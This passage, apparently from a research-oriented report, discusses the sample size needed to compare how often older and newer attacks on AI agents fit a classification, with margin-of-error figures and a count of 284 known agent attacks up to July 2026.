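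The test would also need a fairly large sample. If 70 of 100 older attacks and 60 of 100 newer ones fitted exactly, the ten-point difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance alone could explain it. With 350 attacks in each group, the margin would be about 7 points. Truong-Le and colleagues found only 284 distinct attacks on agents in everything they reviewed up to July 2026, so a researcher who started from that date might have to wait for enough new attacks or include attacks on other kinds of AI system.
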